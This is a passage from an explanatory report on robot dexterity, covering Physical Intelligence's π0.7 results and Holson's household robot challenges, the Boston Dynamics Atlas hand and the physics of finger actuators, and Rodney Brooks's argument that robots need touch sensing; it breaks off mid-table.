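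The tests covered folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. The robot had 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts from a basket, fold it and stack it, and 500 seconds to do the same with a button-up shirt, one of the hardest of 11 kinds of laundry. It had 200 seconds to grind and tamp coffee, lock the filter holder into a professional machine and serve a double espresso, and 600 seconds to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a finished box and stack it. Throughput, the number of successes per hour, more than doubled for the button-up shirt and the espresso, and failure rates fell by roughly half. Halving failures can double throughput by itself only if the robot was failing in at least two-thirds of its attempts, so the robot probably also became faster.

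Amin and colleagues also had the robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs are good evidence of reliability, but they don't give a failure rate, because a robot can make a mistake, such as spilling a coffee, and keep going. Each task had its own specially trained version of the model.

### Holson's challenge tasks

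Benjie Holson's household Olympics, which include the dress shirt, have 15 tasks in five events, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each. An entrant wins with one uncut video at normal speed. Benjie chose tasks that he thought would need new techniques, because robots trained on demonstrations generally had no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and a precision of one to three centimetres. He published the list in September 2025. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) appeared three months later and reported results in every event:

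| Event | Best task completed | Medal |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Open a self-closing door and go through it | Gold |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out | Silver |
| Tools | Unlock a lock with a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Pick up mock dog mess with a bag | Silver |
| Wet tasks | Wash a greasy pan | Gold |

Across the tasks, the robot averaged a 52% success rate and 72% progress toward completion. Most of the work was collecting recordings, which took under nine hours for most tasks and about eight for the sock. Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same tasks, without the earlier robot training, and it never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. This comparison is probably the most informative result, because it shows how much learning from a few hours of recordings depends on what a model has already learned from other robot tasks.

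Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11 of the 15 tasks as done. That total appears to include peeling an orange, which Physical Intelligence's robot managed only with a tool. The rules forbid tools for that task, and the company did not claim the medal. In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange with its hands alone, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with the tool, according to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Xingdong Era's robot also beat Physical Intelligence's times for the key and sock tasks.

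Holson had expected the silver and gold tasks to take most of a year and the hardest up to a year and a half. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do, and he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. His list is useful for forecasting because he set the tasks in advance and Physical Intelligence had no part in choosing them. But it only tracks when a robot first completes each task, and a robot that fails half the time is far from useful at home. Holson also said the robot might not work with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

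### One model, many tasks

Physical Intelligence had trained separately for each of Holson's tasks, as it had for the espresso and the laundry. With π0.7, Ai and colleagues wanted one model that could do such tasks without separate training, and that could learn from all their recordings, including failures and slow or clumsy attempts. Training on such a mix would normally make a model mediocre, so they labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot performs a task, they prompt the model for high speed, a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

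A second network, adapted from an image generator, can also draw how the scene should look a few seconds later. The picture can show details that an instruction such as "open the fridge door" leaves out, like how to grip the handle.

The single model roughly matched the specially trained versions on espresso, laundry and boxes, and completed more button-up shirts and boxes per hour. Its performance comes partly from copying those versions, because its training data included recordings of them performing tasks.

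The test that drew the most attention used a pair of UR5e arms, an industrial model larger and heavier than the arms operators had used to record most of the folding demonstrations. π0.7 had trained on other tasks with the UR5e arms, but not on folding laundry with them. Each trial began with a T-shirt flat on a table. The robot had to make three folds, each aligned to within five inches (13 cm), and earn full marks for the folded shirt's appearance.

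Ai and colleagues compared it with ten of their most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely. The operators had folded shirts with the smaller arms but never with these. Each operator had three attempts and no warm-up.

| | Average progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, with generated pictures | 85.6% | 80% |
| Ten human operators, 30 attempts | 90.9% | 80.6% |

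The two success rates are almost the same, but the test is too small to show that the robot and the operators are equally good. A success rate of 80% in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate from 63% to 90%. The operators' figure is also slightly odd, because no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%. The operators were also using unfamiliar machines by remote control. They could fold a T-shirt with their own hands nearly every time, and would probably have improved with the arms after an hour's practice.

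The result is still an advance, because π0.7 did more than replay old movements. Operators of the smaller arms usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 came straight down from above, which suited their shape and position better. If this kind of transfer works widely, companies could record tasks on cheap, light arms and use the results on heavy industrial ones.

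π0.7 was weaker on whole tasks it had not practised. Told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through each step, though that counts as an intervention. The researchers then used the spoken instructions to train a planner, which let the robot do the task alone about as well as it had with coaching. They searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related public data, so the appliance was not entirely new. Ai and colleagues put success at often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and at 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

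### The argument over data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a "100,000-year data gap" separates robots from language models. One person would need roughly that long to read all the text used to train a large language model. At 240 words a minute, without stopping, 100,000 years of reading comes to about 12.6 trillion words.

Robot datasets are tiny by that standard. Lou and colleagues trained LM-X on more than 20,000 hours (about 2.3 years) of recordings from real robots. If 10,000 operators each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would need about 44 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

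Generalist AI, another robotics company, is more optimistic. It reports that performance improves predictably as it trains on more manipulation data. Researchers usually describe such a relationship, called a scaling law, with a formula like

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_0}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *L* is the model's prediction error, *D* is the amount of data, and *D*₀ and α are constants fitted to experiments. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would halve the error. A company that trusts the curve can work out in advance what a larger dataset will buy.

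Goldberg and Generalist AI could both be right. Prediction error can fall smoothly but slowly as data increases, and lower error does not translate directly into a higher success rate. A model could predict nearly every movement well and still fail at the few moments that determine success, such as when a key meets the lock. Holson's rule of thumb is that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Going from 20,000 hours to 100,000 years would take fewer than five such steps, but nobody knows how many steps today's robots are from general dexterity.

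The gap also depends on treating an hour of reading and an hour of robot work as equivalent, and there is good evidence that hours differ greatly in value. π0.7 got much worse at new short tasks when Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, while removing a random fifth did far less harm. They also ranked their laundry recordings and trained on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and then on all of them. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings when they included the speed and quality labels, but could decline when they left the labels out. A scaling law fitted to one company's recordings may therefore not hold for another's.

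Some of the missing data may not have to come from robots. In *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model less than half the size of π0.7 on about 9,800 hours of public robot recordings, roughly 70% of them simulated. They added videos of people using their hands, along with target movements derived from still photographs. The photographs helped significantly, although they contain no information about friction or force. π0.7 also learned from videos of people. The 100,000-year figure probably overstates how much robot data general dexterity would need, but it is a fair measure of how far robotics is from having a ready-made source of data like the web. The scaling results are better evidence that progress will continue than of when general dexterity will arrive.

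### How the models do in other hands

Nearly all the results so far come from Physical Intelligence, using its own robots. Other groups have mostly tested π0 and π0.5, which the company released publicly, and often report much lower scores. In the DexJoCo simulations, π0.5's success at hammering a nail collapsed when the scene's appearance varied. On another benchmark, MolmoSpaces, π0.5 scored 20.5%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from Multiverse Computing, which was promoting a compressed version of π0.5 that scored 30.8%.

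Similar models from other developers have the same weakness. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tasks, and LIBERO-Plus changes the conditions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, report these success rates, with the best of their own models in the last row:

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus average | Camera changed | Robot's starting pose changed | Lighting changed |
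|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 88.7% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 49.1% | 18.8% | 45.7% | 83.2% |
| 4D-WAM | 98.6% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 64.3% | 94.3% |
| WM-MoT | 97.9% | 76.2% | 59.7% | 53.5% | 97.6% |

All four models score almost perfectly on the original test, but their rankings change completely when conditions vary. Changes in lighting have fairly little effect, but moving the camera lowers performance a lot, presumably because the models have learned to associate positions in the image with arm movements, and those associations no longer hold when the camera moves.

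The weakness may be fixable, and the scores in the table have not proved a lasting limit, at least in simulation. Liang and colleagues report 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus for CogACT2, which describes every movement relative to the camera instead of the robot's base. They found that mixing the two kinds of description in training lowered performance.

The closest thing to an outside comparison on real robots comes from a competitor. Lou and colleagues tested LM-X and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 on seven tasks across four kinds of robot. LM-X's average success rate was 73.5%, and GR00T's was 50.7%. LM-X did better on five tasks, the same on one and worse on one. Developers usually know how to get the best from their own model, so the gap may be exaggerated.

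These scores are consistent with the ones from Physical Intelligence. The company's best figures are for tasks, robots and camera positions that its training data cover well, while the outside tests use older models and deliberately change the conditions. A buyer whose kitchen or factory differs from the training data should expect results closer to the lower figures, at least until the model has trained on recordings made there.

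### Opening the models to developers

Physical Intelligence is now selling that last step as a service. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (13 October 2026) announced a test version of an interface that lets other companies use the company's latest models. A developer uploads recordings from its own robot, and Physical Intelligence trains a version of the model on them and runs it in the cloud. The developer then tries the model and records more examples of the situations where it failed.

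One early user, Almond, makes a two-armed robot that it hopes will eventually build itself. After four days of this process, the robot could remove rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly, though self-sufficiency would require robots to do thousands of such jobs, including making the motors and chips. Another user, Actor, had a wheel loader fill a dump truck on a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab.

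Most of the early users' robots depended on a network connection to the company's computers, and some had trouble with it. A robot that needs a new chunk of movements every half-second cannot keep working during a long outage, so people also have to keep the connection running.

The company has yet to show that customers will pay. Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that it was in talks in late October to raise at least a billion dollars.

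## The Atlas hand and the limits of hand hardware

Physical Intelligence's robots did their folding, unlocking and scrubbing with two-jaw grippers. Other companies are betting that robots need fingers. On 1 October 2026, Boston Dynamics unveiled a new hand for its humanoid robot Atlas, with three fingers and a thumb. Its engineers explained why they chose not to copy the human hand more closely, so the hand is a good case for asking whether hardware or control policies hold robots back. The answer matters for forecasts because hardware and software improve at different speeds.

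### Three fingers and a thumb

Atlas's new hand has 13 degrees of freedom, four in the thumb and three in each finger. The previous hand had seven across three digits. According to Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026), Boston Dynamics designed the old hand to grip many kinds of object and the new one to manipulate them. The thumb can slide its tip across the other fingers and pinch an object against any of them. The hand is about the size of a large human hand, so it suits ordinary tools and workspaces. Фокин's *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* (2026) reports that its fingers spread much wider than a person's.

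In the company's video, Atlas fits a bit into an electric drill, grips the handle and presses the button to bore a hole in wood. It also turns a small nut onto a bolt with its fingertips, rotates a drumstick within its hand and moves two golf balls at once, according to Financial News' *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고* (2026), a South Korean report. The video does not make clear how often Atlas succeeds at these tasks.

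Each joint contains an actuator, which is a motor and the parts that let it drive the joint. All 13 actuators are identical, and technicians can replace them one at a time. Губайловский notes in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида* that the hand also avoids the fragile cables that usually run through a robot's finger joints. The joints are backdrivable, so a push on a finger turns the motor behind it. This helps the robot sense contact through its joints, while pressure sensors on the fingertips and palm detect lighter touches.

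The engineers left out the little finger to keep the hand simple. Staff strapped their little fingers to their ring fingers for a day to find out what they could no longer do, and the team decided that a fifth digit was not worth three more actuators. That would have meant 23% more actuators to buy, power and repair. The experiment was short, and the staff still had human skin and reflexes in their other fingers. But the conclusion fits the tests by Liconti and colleagues, in which going from three fingers to five added little. Homes may be different. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* reports that Figure, another humanoid company, believes household robots need more than three digits.

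Boston Dynamics also reduced the grip force slightly. Earlier versions were stronger than they needed to be, and a weaker grip is easier to control. The new hand can still carry more than 45 kg.

### How gears add force and hide contact

*How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview in which Alberto Rodriguez, Boston Dynamics' director of robot behaviour, called hands "a ruthless design trade-off" and said that many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. IEEE Spectrum judged that hands with everything packed into a human-sized shape are very fragile, very expensive or both, and for now are good only for research and demonstrations.

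The trade-off begins with the lack of space for motors. A robot's leg has room for a large motor with few gears. A motor that fits in a finger produces little torque, or turning force, so it needs gears that exchange speed for torque. The force at the fingertip is

$$F=\frac{\tau\,G\,\eta}{L}$$

where τ is the motor's torque, *G* is the gear ratio (the number of motor turns for each turn of the joint), η is the share of torque left after friction in the gears, and *L* is the distance from the joint to the fingertip.

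A small motor with a torque of 0.01 newton-metres, a gear ratio of 100 and an efficiency (η) of 0.7 produces 0.01 × 100 × 0.7 / 0.07 = 10 newtons at the tip of a 7 cm finger, about the weight of a kilogram. Without gears, the same motor would produce 0.14 newtons, enough to hold up about three sheets of paper. If the motor spins 6,000 times a minute, the geared joint bends through a right angle in a quarter of a second. A gear ratio of 200 would double the force but also double the time the joint takes to bend.

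Gears also multiply the motor's friction. If friction uses up 3% of the motor's torque, an object must press on the fingertip with about 0.43 newtons, the weight of 44 grams, before the motor turns. A policy that estimates contact from the motor's current could miss any lighter contact. With a gear ratio of 10, the threshold would fall to about 4 grams, but the finger could push with only about 1 newton.

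Collisions get worse even faster, because the motor's resistance to sudden movement grows with the square of the gear ratio. To something striking the fingertip, the spinning part of the motor feels like an extra mass

$$m=\frac{J\,G^2}{L^2}$$

where *J* is its rotational inertia. For a plausible *J* of 10⁻⁷ kg·m², a ratio of 100 adds about 200 grams at the tip of a finger that might itself weigh 30 grams. A ratio of 200 adds about 800 grams. When the finger hits a table, the gear teeth take much of that shock. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, a survey of hand designs, warns that simple interactions can easily destroy a hand whose joints are not backdrivable, since hands collide with things constantly. Some lost grip force can therefore be a good bargain if it allows a lower gear ratio.

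The example also shows why strength figures are hard to compare. The joint that can hold 10 newtons at the fingertip can hold 35 newtons at a point 2 cm from the joint, so a hand that can carry a heavy bag on its curled fingers may still have a weak pinch.

### Motors in the joints or in the forearm

The human body avoids the space problem because most of the muscles that bend the fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons. Tesla moved the hand motors to the forearm in the third generation of its Optimus humanoid, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. Motors there can be larger, and the fingers can be lighter and faster.

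Moving the motors out of the hand can make the end of the arm much lighter. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026), a report from a Shanghai AI conference in July, lists the Pantheon Hand 20, with motors outside the hand, at 290 grams with a grip of 500 newtons. The Linker Hand O30, with a motor for each joint inside the hand, weighs 740 grams. The Pantheon figure presumably leaves out the motors, so the whole arm may be no lighter.

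Tendons bring friction of their own. A cable that bends around guides loses tension according to

$$T_{\text{out}}=T_{\text{in}}\,e^{-\mu\varphi}$$

where μ is the coefficient of friction and φ is the total angle through which the cable bends, in radians. With μ at 0.1 and a total bend of 180 degrees, 73% of the motor's pull reaches the finger. If the wrist bends the cable another 60 degrees, only 66% does. The fingertip becomes about a tenth weaker although the motor is pulling just as hard, and the controller has to allow for that. Cables also stretch and wear.

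Motors in the joints avoid these losses and are easier to simulate than tendons, which OpenAI's simulator left out. Boston Dynamics designed the Atlas hand to be simulated accurately, and Фокин reports that the company has begun moving policies trained in a simulator to the real hand. But all the motors have to fit inside the hand. Makers such as Sharpa and Wuji use small motors with high gear ratios and rely on software to make the fingers yield when something pushes them. People in the industry often call these hands "direct-drive" even though they have gears.

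### Joints and prices

The table compares the Atlas hand with a human hand, two commercial hands and a research design. The joint counts for the human hand and the O30 come from Gasgoo, and the Sharpa and CRAFT figures come from *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*.

| Hand | Independently driven joints | Location of motors | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 20–22 | Muscles, mostly in the forearm | About 420 g in a 70 kg adult |
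| Atlas | 13 | In the joints | Carries over 45 kg |
| Linker Hand O30 | 20 | In the joints | 740 g, rated load of 30 kg |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 | In the joints | Often over $50,000 |
| CRAFT | 15, plus 5 that move passively | Outside the fingers, with tendons | About $600 |

The figure for the human hand is generous, because people usually can't bend the top joint of a finger separately from the one below it. Some Chinese makers have far exceeded that figure. In July, Future Human Intelligence announced a hand with 42 independent degrees of freedom, about twice as many as a human hand has. The Atlas hand has far fewer than either, which is some evidence that a company planning to use its hands in factories values other things more than degrees of freedom.

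Prices vary even more than joint counts. CRAFT is a 3D-printed hand with published plans, and it can pick up a raspberry without crushing it. A pair of Sharpa hands costs over $100,000, which can be more than the rest of the robot. Linkerbot, which also makes the O30, sells a simpler hand with six degrees of freedom for roughly $1,500. There is little to learn from a low price about how long a hand will last.

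### Breakage and sales

*Robot Hands Are Getting Better* calls robot hands "notoriously finicky". Even tough ones designed as prosthetics are less reliable than human hands, which heal. In an older Smithsonian Magazine article, Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said that packing many motors into a small space makes humanlike hands delicate, expensive and hard to maintain, and that industry did not widely use them.

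More joints also mean more parts that can fail. If each actuator had an independent 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 23% for a hand with 13 actuators, 28% with 16, and 33% with 20. Real failures are not independent, because one fall can break several fingers. Boston Dynamics listed surviving a fall or a knock against a table among the main challenges for the earlier Atlas gripper.

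1X, which makes the home robot Neo, has given one of the few lifetime figures for a robot hand. It says the hand's wrist joints have passed two million cycles under load, Koetsier reports in *Neo's amazing new hands*. A wrist that bent ten times a minute for eight hours a day would reach that total in about 14 months. That would be respectable for a household robot but short for a factory machine, although the wrists may last much longer than the test. The figure also doesn't cover the finger joints, which are smaller and may move more often.

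For a business, the important number is a hand's price divided by its working life. A $50,000 hand that lasted 2,000 hours, about a year of single shifts, would cost $25 an hour. A $600 hand that lasted 100 hours would cost $6 an hour, but someone would have to replace it 20 times a year. These lifetimes are invented, but the example shows why Boston Dynamics cares so much about quick repairs.

Engineers can make hands tougher if they accept other drawbacks. The German Aerospace Center built one that withstood hammer blows (BioSpace, *Building a Super Robust Robot Hand, Institute of Robotics and Mechatronics Reveals*). Shadow Robot developed a rugged hand with Google DeepMind for machine-learning experiments. Five motors drive the four joints of each finger, and the fingertip pushes with 10 newtons (New Atlas, *Dexterous robot hand can take a beating in the name of AI research*). Soft hands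 may avoid some of the fragile parts. Ma's (2025) review of soft hands mentions air-driven fabric bellows rated for millions of cycles.

The evidence on sales is mostly indirect. More than 20 companies showed dexterous hands at the Shanghai conference, and Linkerbot was seeking a valuation of $6 billion. These facts suggest that investors and manufacturers expect a large market, but not how many hands are doing paid work. If IEEE Spectrum is right that human-sized hands are good only for research and demonstrations, most buyers so far are probably laboratories and robot developers.

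### Is hardware the bottleneck?

Having a person control the robot remotely can help separate the limits of the hand from those of the policy. If the person can do a task that the policy can't, the hardware is good enough for that task and the problem is the policy. If the person also fails, the cause may be the hand, its sensors or the remote controls.

By this test, policies have been the main limit on many household tasks. Physical Intelligence trained its robots for Holson's challenges on recordings of simple grippers doing the tasks, so the grippers could turn a sock inside out or use a key before any policy had learned to. The company's operators could also fold T-shirts well with unfamiliar arms, although each arm had only two jaws and the operators could feel very little of what the jaws touched.

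DEXTERA, one of the simulation studies, supports the same conclusion for hands with fingers. Its robots did far better when they replayed prepared motions than when policies chose the movements, so the hands were physically capable of most of the tasks.

*Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes more delicate work by a hand from the Chinese company Agilink. A master of Suzhou embroidery helped train the hand, which learned to split strands of silk, thread a needle and stitch. If a hand can be that precise, a lack of precision is probably not what stops robots from doing most ordinary chores.

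However, successful demonstrations with grippers are a biased sample. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* points out that people don't get to see demonstrations of things that don't work. A single two-jaw gripper can't turn an object within its grasp or hold an ordinary drill by the handle while pulling the trigger, and it has trouble holding long, thin objects firmly. Physical Intelligence's gripper didn't fit into a shirt sleeve, and a better policy couldn't have changed that.

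Engineers can get around some of these limits. A robot can turn a screwdriver around by passing it to its other arm, and a factory can bolt a drill to a robot's arm. These workarounds take time, space or preparation for a particular job, which is often fine on a production line. A robot with general dexterity would have to manage with whatever tools it found.

Remote control has also exposed problems with hands. At the Beijing games, robots struggled to drive nails even with a person controlling every movement. The cause could have been a weak grip, poor touch feedback or clumsy controls, so a better policy might not have been enough.

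Policies are therefore probably the main bottleneck for tasks that people can already do through a robot, while hardware limits how many such tasks there are and whether the robot can do them all day. The two problems also affect each other. A hand that breaks often makes it harder to collect recordings or practise by trial and error, and one that is hard to simulate makes policies more expensive to train.

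### Which is improving faster

Joint counts have risen slowly. The Shadow Hand, from 2005, has as many driven joints as Linker's flagship hand in 2026. Price and choice have improved more. Researchers can now build a version of the LEAP hand with 22 degrees of freedom for about $3,000. Atlas's hands went from seven degrees of freedom to 13 in one generation, though Boston Dynamics could have bought hands with more joints years earlier.

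Policies have changed more than hand hardware has. In 2019 OpenAI needed months of training for a single cube, while by late 2025 Physical Intelligence could teach a pretrained model most of Holson's tasks from a few hours of recordings per task. These projects used different hands and very different tasks, so they don't give a ratio between the two rates of progress, but developers can now add a new skill much faster.

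*Robot Hands Are Getting Better* predicts good, dexterous hands for a few thousand dollars within five years. That seems likely for price and joint count, because research designs are already close. Durability is harder to predict. Developers can retrain and retest a policy within days, but finding out whether a finger survives three years of factory work takes three years, unless a faster wear test proves reliable.

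## The sense of touch and Rodney Brooks's case against learning from video

Physical Intelligence's robots folded laundry and turned keys using cameras and joint positions, without touch sensors in their grippers. In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots without a rich sense of touch would never be as good with their hands as people. He mainly criticized Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing jobs such as folding T-shirts.

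If Brooks is right, companies could collect far more video without getting much closer to general dexterity. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it bothers with them when humanoids will soon do the work. But he has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, and readers can check most of his argument.

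### The argument step by step

Brooks reasons roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks learned to recognize speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data. In each case, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem.
2. Those forms grew out of older technologies for recording speech, pictures and writing so that people could use them at another time and place.
3. No such technologies exist for recording, storing, sending and replaying touch.
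4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. Videos of hands leave touch out, so a network trained on them will not learn dexterity.

Speech is his clearest example of the first two steps. The software typically samples the sound about 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Telephone engineers developed much of this processing to fit more calls on a wire. For images, Brooks points to convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture. Studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys inspired their design. Language models break text into fragments from a set of about 50,000, and GPT-3 turned each fragment into a list of 12,288 numbers.

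The first step is weaker than it sounds, because some newer models have much less biology built in. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VA 2.0, a robot model that cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and learns how the patches relate. A network for touch might not need a careful copy of human skin either.

Brooks argues more usefully that if a listener can understand a compressed phone call, the signal must contain everything needed to understand speech. By the same test, if an operator can do a task through a robot while feeling almost nothing, vision provides enough information for that task. Physical Intelligence's operators did this with many of Holson's household challenges, which Brooks had cited to show how far robots were from human dexterity. The company's policies then learned the tasks from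 recordings of robots, so they don't refute his claim about videos of human hands, but they do show that a robot can do more by sight than his essay suggests.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. A policy usually maps the current sensor readings to the next action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Some newer systems have a separate planner. The one in LingBot-VA 2.0 runs about twice a second and splits a goal into smaller steps. It checks from camera images whether each step is finished, but it can't use touch to detect that a step has gone wrong.

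### Numb fingers

Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with numb fingertips, she repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. The videos show only one person doing one task, so they illustrate the importance of touch but don't provide a general estimate of it.

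A controlled study, partly from the same university, supports the general point. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) had 11 people move small metal pegs between a tray and holes half a millimetre wider than the pegs. A surgeon then numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of one hand. Everyone could still do the task, but they were much slower and pressed with different forces. Salt-water injections did not have this effect. People's eyes normally moved ahead to the next target, but with numb fingers they watched the hand more closely, which made up for only part of the lost touch. In the first experiment, their gaze led the hand by 159 milliseconds before the injection and by 73 milliseconds after it.

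Brooks also says that the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. The number is right, but it counts nerve fibres. Johansson and Vallbo (1983), in *Tactile sensory coding in the glabrous skin of the human hand*, give it as the number of "units", each of which is a fibre together with its endings. One fibre can branch to many endings, and Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, estimate that the palm side of the hand has more than 155,000 endings of one type alone. The 17,000 fibres divide into four types:

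| Type of fibre | Approximate number per hand | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting type I | 7,310 | Moving skin and slow vibration, about 5–40 cycles a second |
| Slowly adapting type I | 4,250 | Edges and steady pressure |
| Slowly adapting type II | 3,230 | Stretching of the skin |
| Fast-adapting type II | 2,200 | Fast vibration, about 100–300 cycles a second |

The number of fibres is the better figure for comparison with a robot, because each fibre carries a separate signal to the brain. At the fingertip, the most common fibres are about 0.9 mm apart. A vibration of a thousandth of a millimetre can trigger the last type.

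The match experiment is also a limited guide to robots because the woman had learned to use matches with a sense of touch and then suddenly lost it, whereas a robot can learn without touch from the beginning. *FELT* (2026) tested this difference with a robot that inserted tubes and pegs, nested cups and wiped with an eraser, in 20 trials of each task. A policy trained and tested with touch succeeded 62.5% of the time on average, and one trained without touch succeeded 45% of the time. When the researchers trained a policy with touch and then replaced its touch readings with zeros, it succeeded 36% of the time. The gap between 45% and 36% could be chance in a test of this size, but if it is real, about a third of the drop from 62.5% to 36% came from the policy relying on a signal that had disappeared.

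People who permanently lose their sense of touch still have trouble after years to adapt. In *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture*, Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019) studied three people without touch or position sense in their arms, who all reported difficulty with everyday manual tasks. Another patient, described in *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping*, could tap his fingers and trace shapes while watching them, but not after about 30 seconds without looking. One of Brooks's readers objected that a woman born without a sense of touch has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires.

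These cases are good evidence that human eyes can't fully replace human touch, but they are weaker evidence about robots, which can have extra cameras on their wrists or even in their fingers.

### How robots measure touch

Robots commonly measure touch in three ways. One is a camera-based sensor such as GelSight, which has a soft skin with a small camera behind it. Coloured lights shine on the inside of the skin from different directions, so the colour at each point shows which way the surface slopes. Software combines the slopes into a detailed map of the dent an object makes. If the skin has dots printed on it, their movement also shows how far the object is pulling the skin sideways.

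Magnetic sensors have small magnets in a soft layer above a chip that measures the magnetic field in three directions. The field of a small magnet weakens with the cube of the distance:

$$B\propto\frac{1}{r^3}$$

If a magnet is 3 mm from the chip and a touch pushes it 0.1 mm closer, the field at the chip grows by about 11%. The chip measures the field in three directions, so the sensor can distinguish a push from a sideways pull, but steel tools and nearby motors can disturb the reading.

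In a capacitive sensor, two conducting plates sit on either side of a soft layer and store electric charge. The amount they store at a given voltage, the capacitance, is

$$C=\frac{\varepsilon A}{d}$$

where ε depends on the material between the plates, *A* is their area and *d* is the gap. Squeezing the gap from 0.20 to 0.18 mm raises the capacitance by 11%. A grid of these cells gives a map of pressure, but a simple cell can't detect a sideways pull.

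The sensors also differ in speed. Recording a vibration takes at least two measurements per cycle, so a camera running at 30 frames a second can't capture vibrations faster than 15 cycles a second. It would miss the fast vibrations that people feel when a tool scrapes or an object slips. Magnetic and capacitive sensors can usually take hundreds of readings a second, but their maps of the contact are much coarser.

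These differences make touch data hard to pool. Two phones that photograph the same cup produce similar pictures, but two robot hands that hold it can produce very different readings. The readings depend on the type of sensor, where it sits, how soft the fingertip is and how hard the hand squeezes. Skins also wear out, and a new one may respond differently. One solution is to keep only what all the sensors have in common. *Dex-X* (2026), which trained a robot hand from human videos and simulated contact, reduced its readings to the strength of each force so that the simulated and real signals would match. This discards the direction of the force, which could have helped the hand detect that an object was about to slip.

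Brooks was right that nobody had a collection of touch recordings comparable to the web's text or video, but researchers have begun to build one. *TouchScale* (2026) contains 500 hours of recorded human vision and touch. Training on these recordings raised a robot policy's average success rate on four tasks, including sorting materials and handling small objects, from 22.5% to 57.5%. Camera-based sensors turn touch into images that ordinary image networks can process, which weakens the claim that touch lacks a suitable form for learning.

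Replaying touch to a person is still difficult. Brooks praises an MIT system in which a person wearing a glove controls a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own. The robot's fingers record what they touch, but the wearer feels only the forces at the joints.

However, robots may not need a huge amount of touch data. *SimpleTouch* (2026) started with a model that had learned from images and added touch only while training for particular tasks. It succeeded in 71.3% of attempts on four real tasks, compared with 62.5% for FTP-1, a policy that had first trained on large amounts of touch data. But FTP-1 sometimes probed an object carefully before acting, which could help with delicate work. If a model that already has good vision needs only a little touch data, the lack of touch recordings will probably delay dexterous robots much less than Brooks implies. He predicts that the first profitable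 humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

### The same robot with and without touch

Several groups in 2026 measured how much touch contributed to their systems by removing it. *TacPAC* (2026) covers five tasks, including inserting an expansion card into a computer and standing an empty bottle upright. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also covers five tasks, and trained its policy on touch recordings from both people and the robot. *ForeTac-VLA* (2026) added touch to a vision-language-action model and tested it on four tasks. The table gives average success rates on real robots.

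| Study | Trials per task | Cameras only | Touch readings added | Touch used more fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FELT* | 20 | 45% | 62.5% | – |
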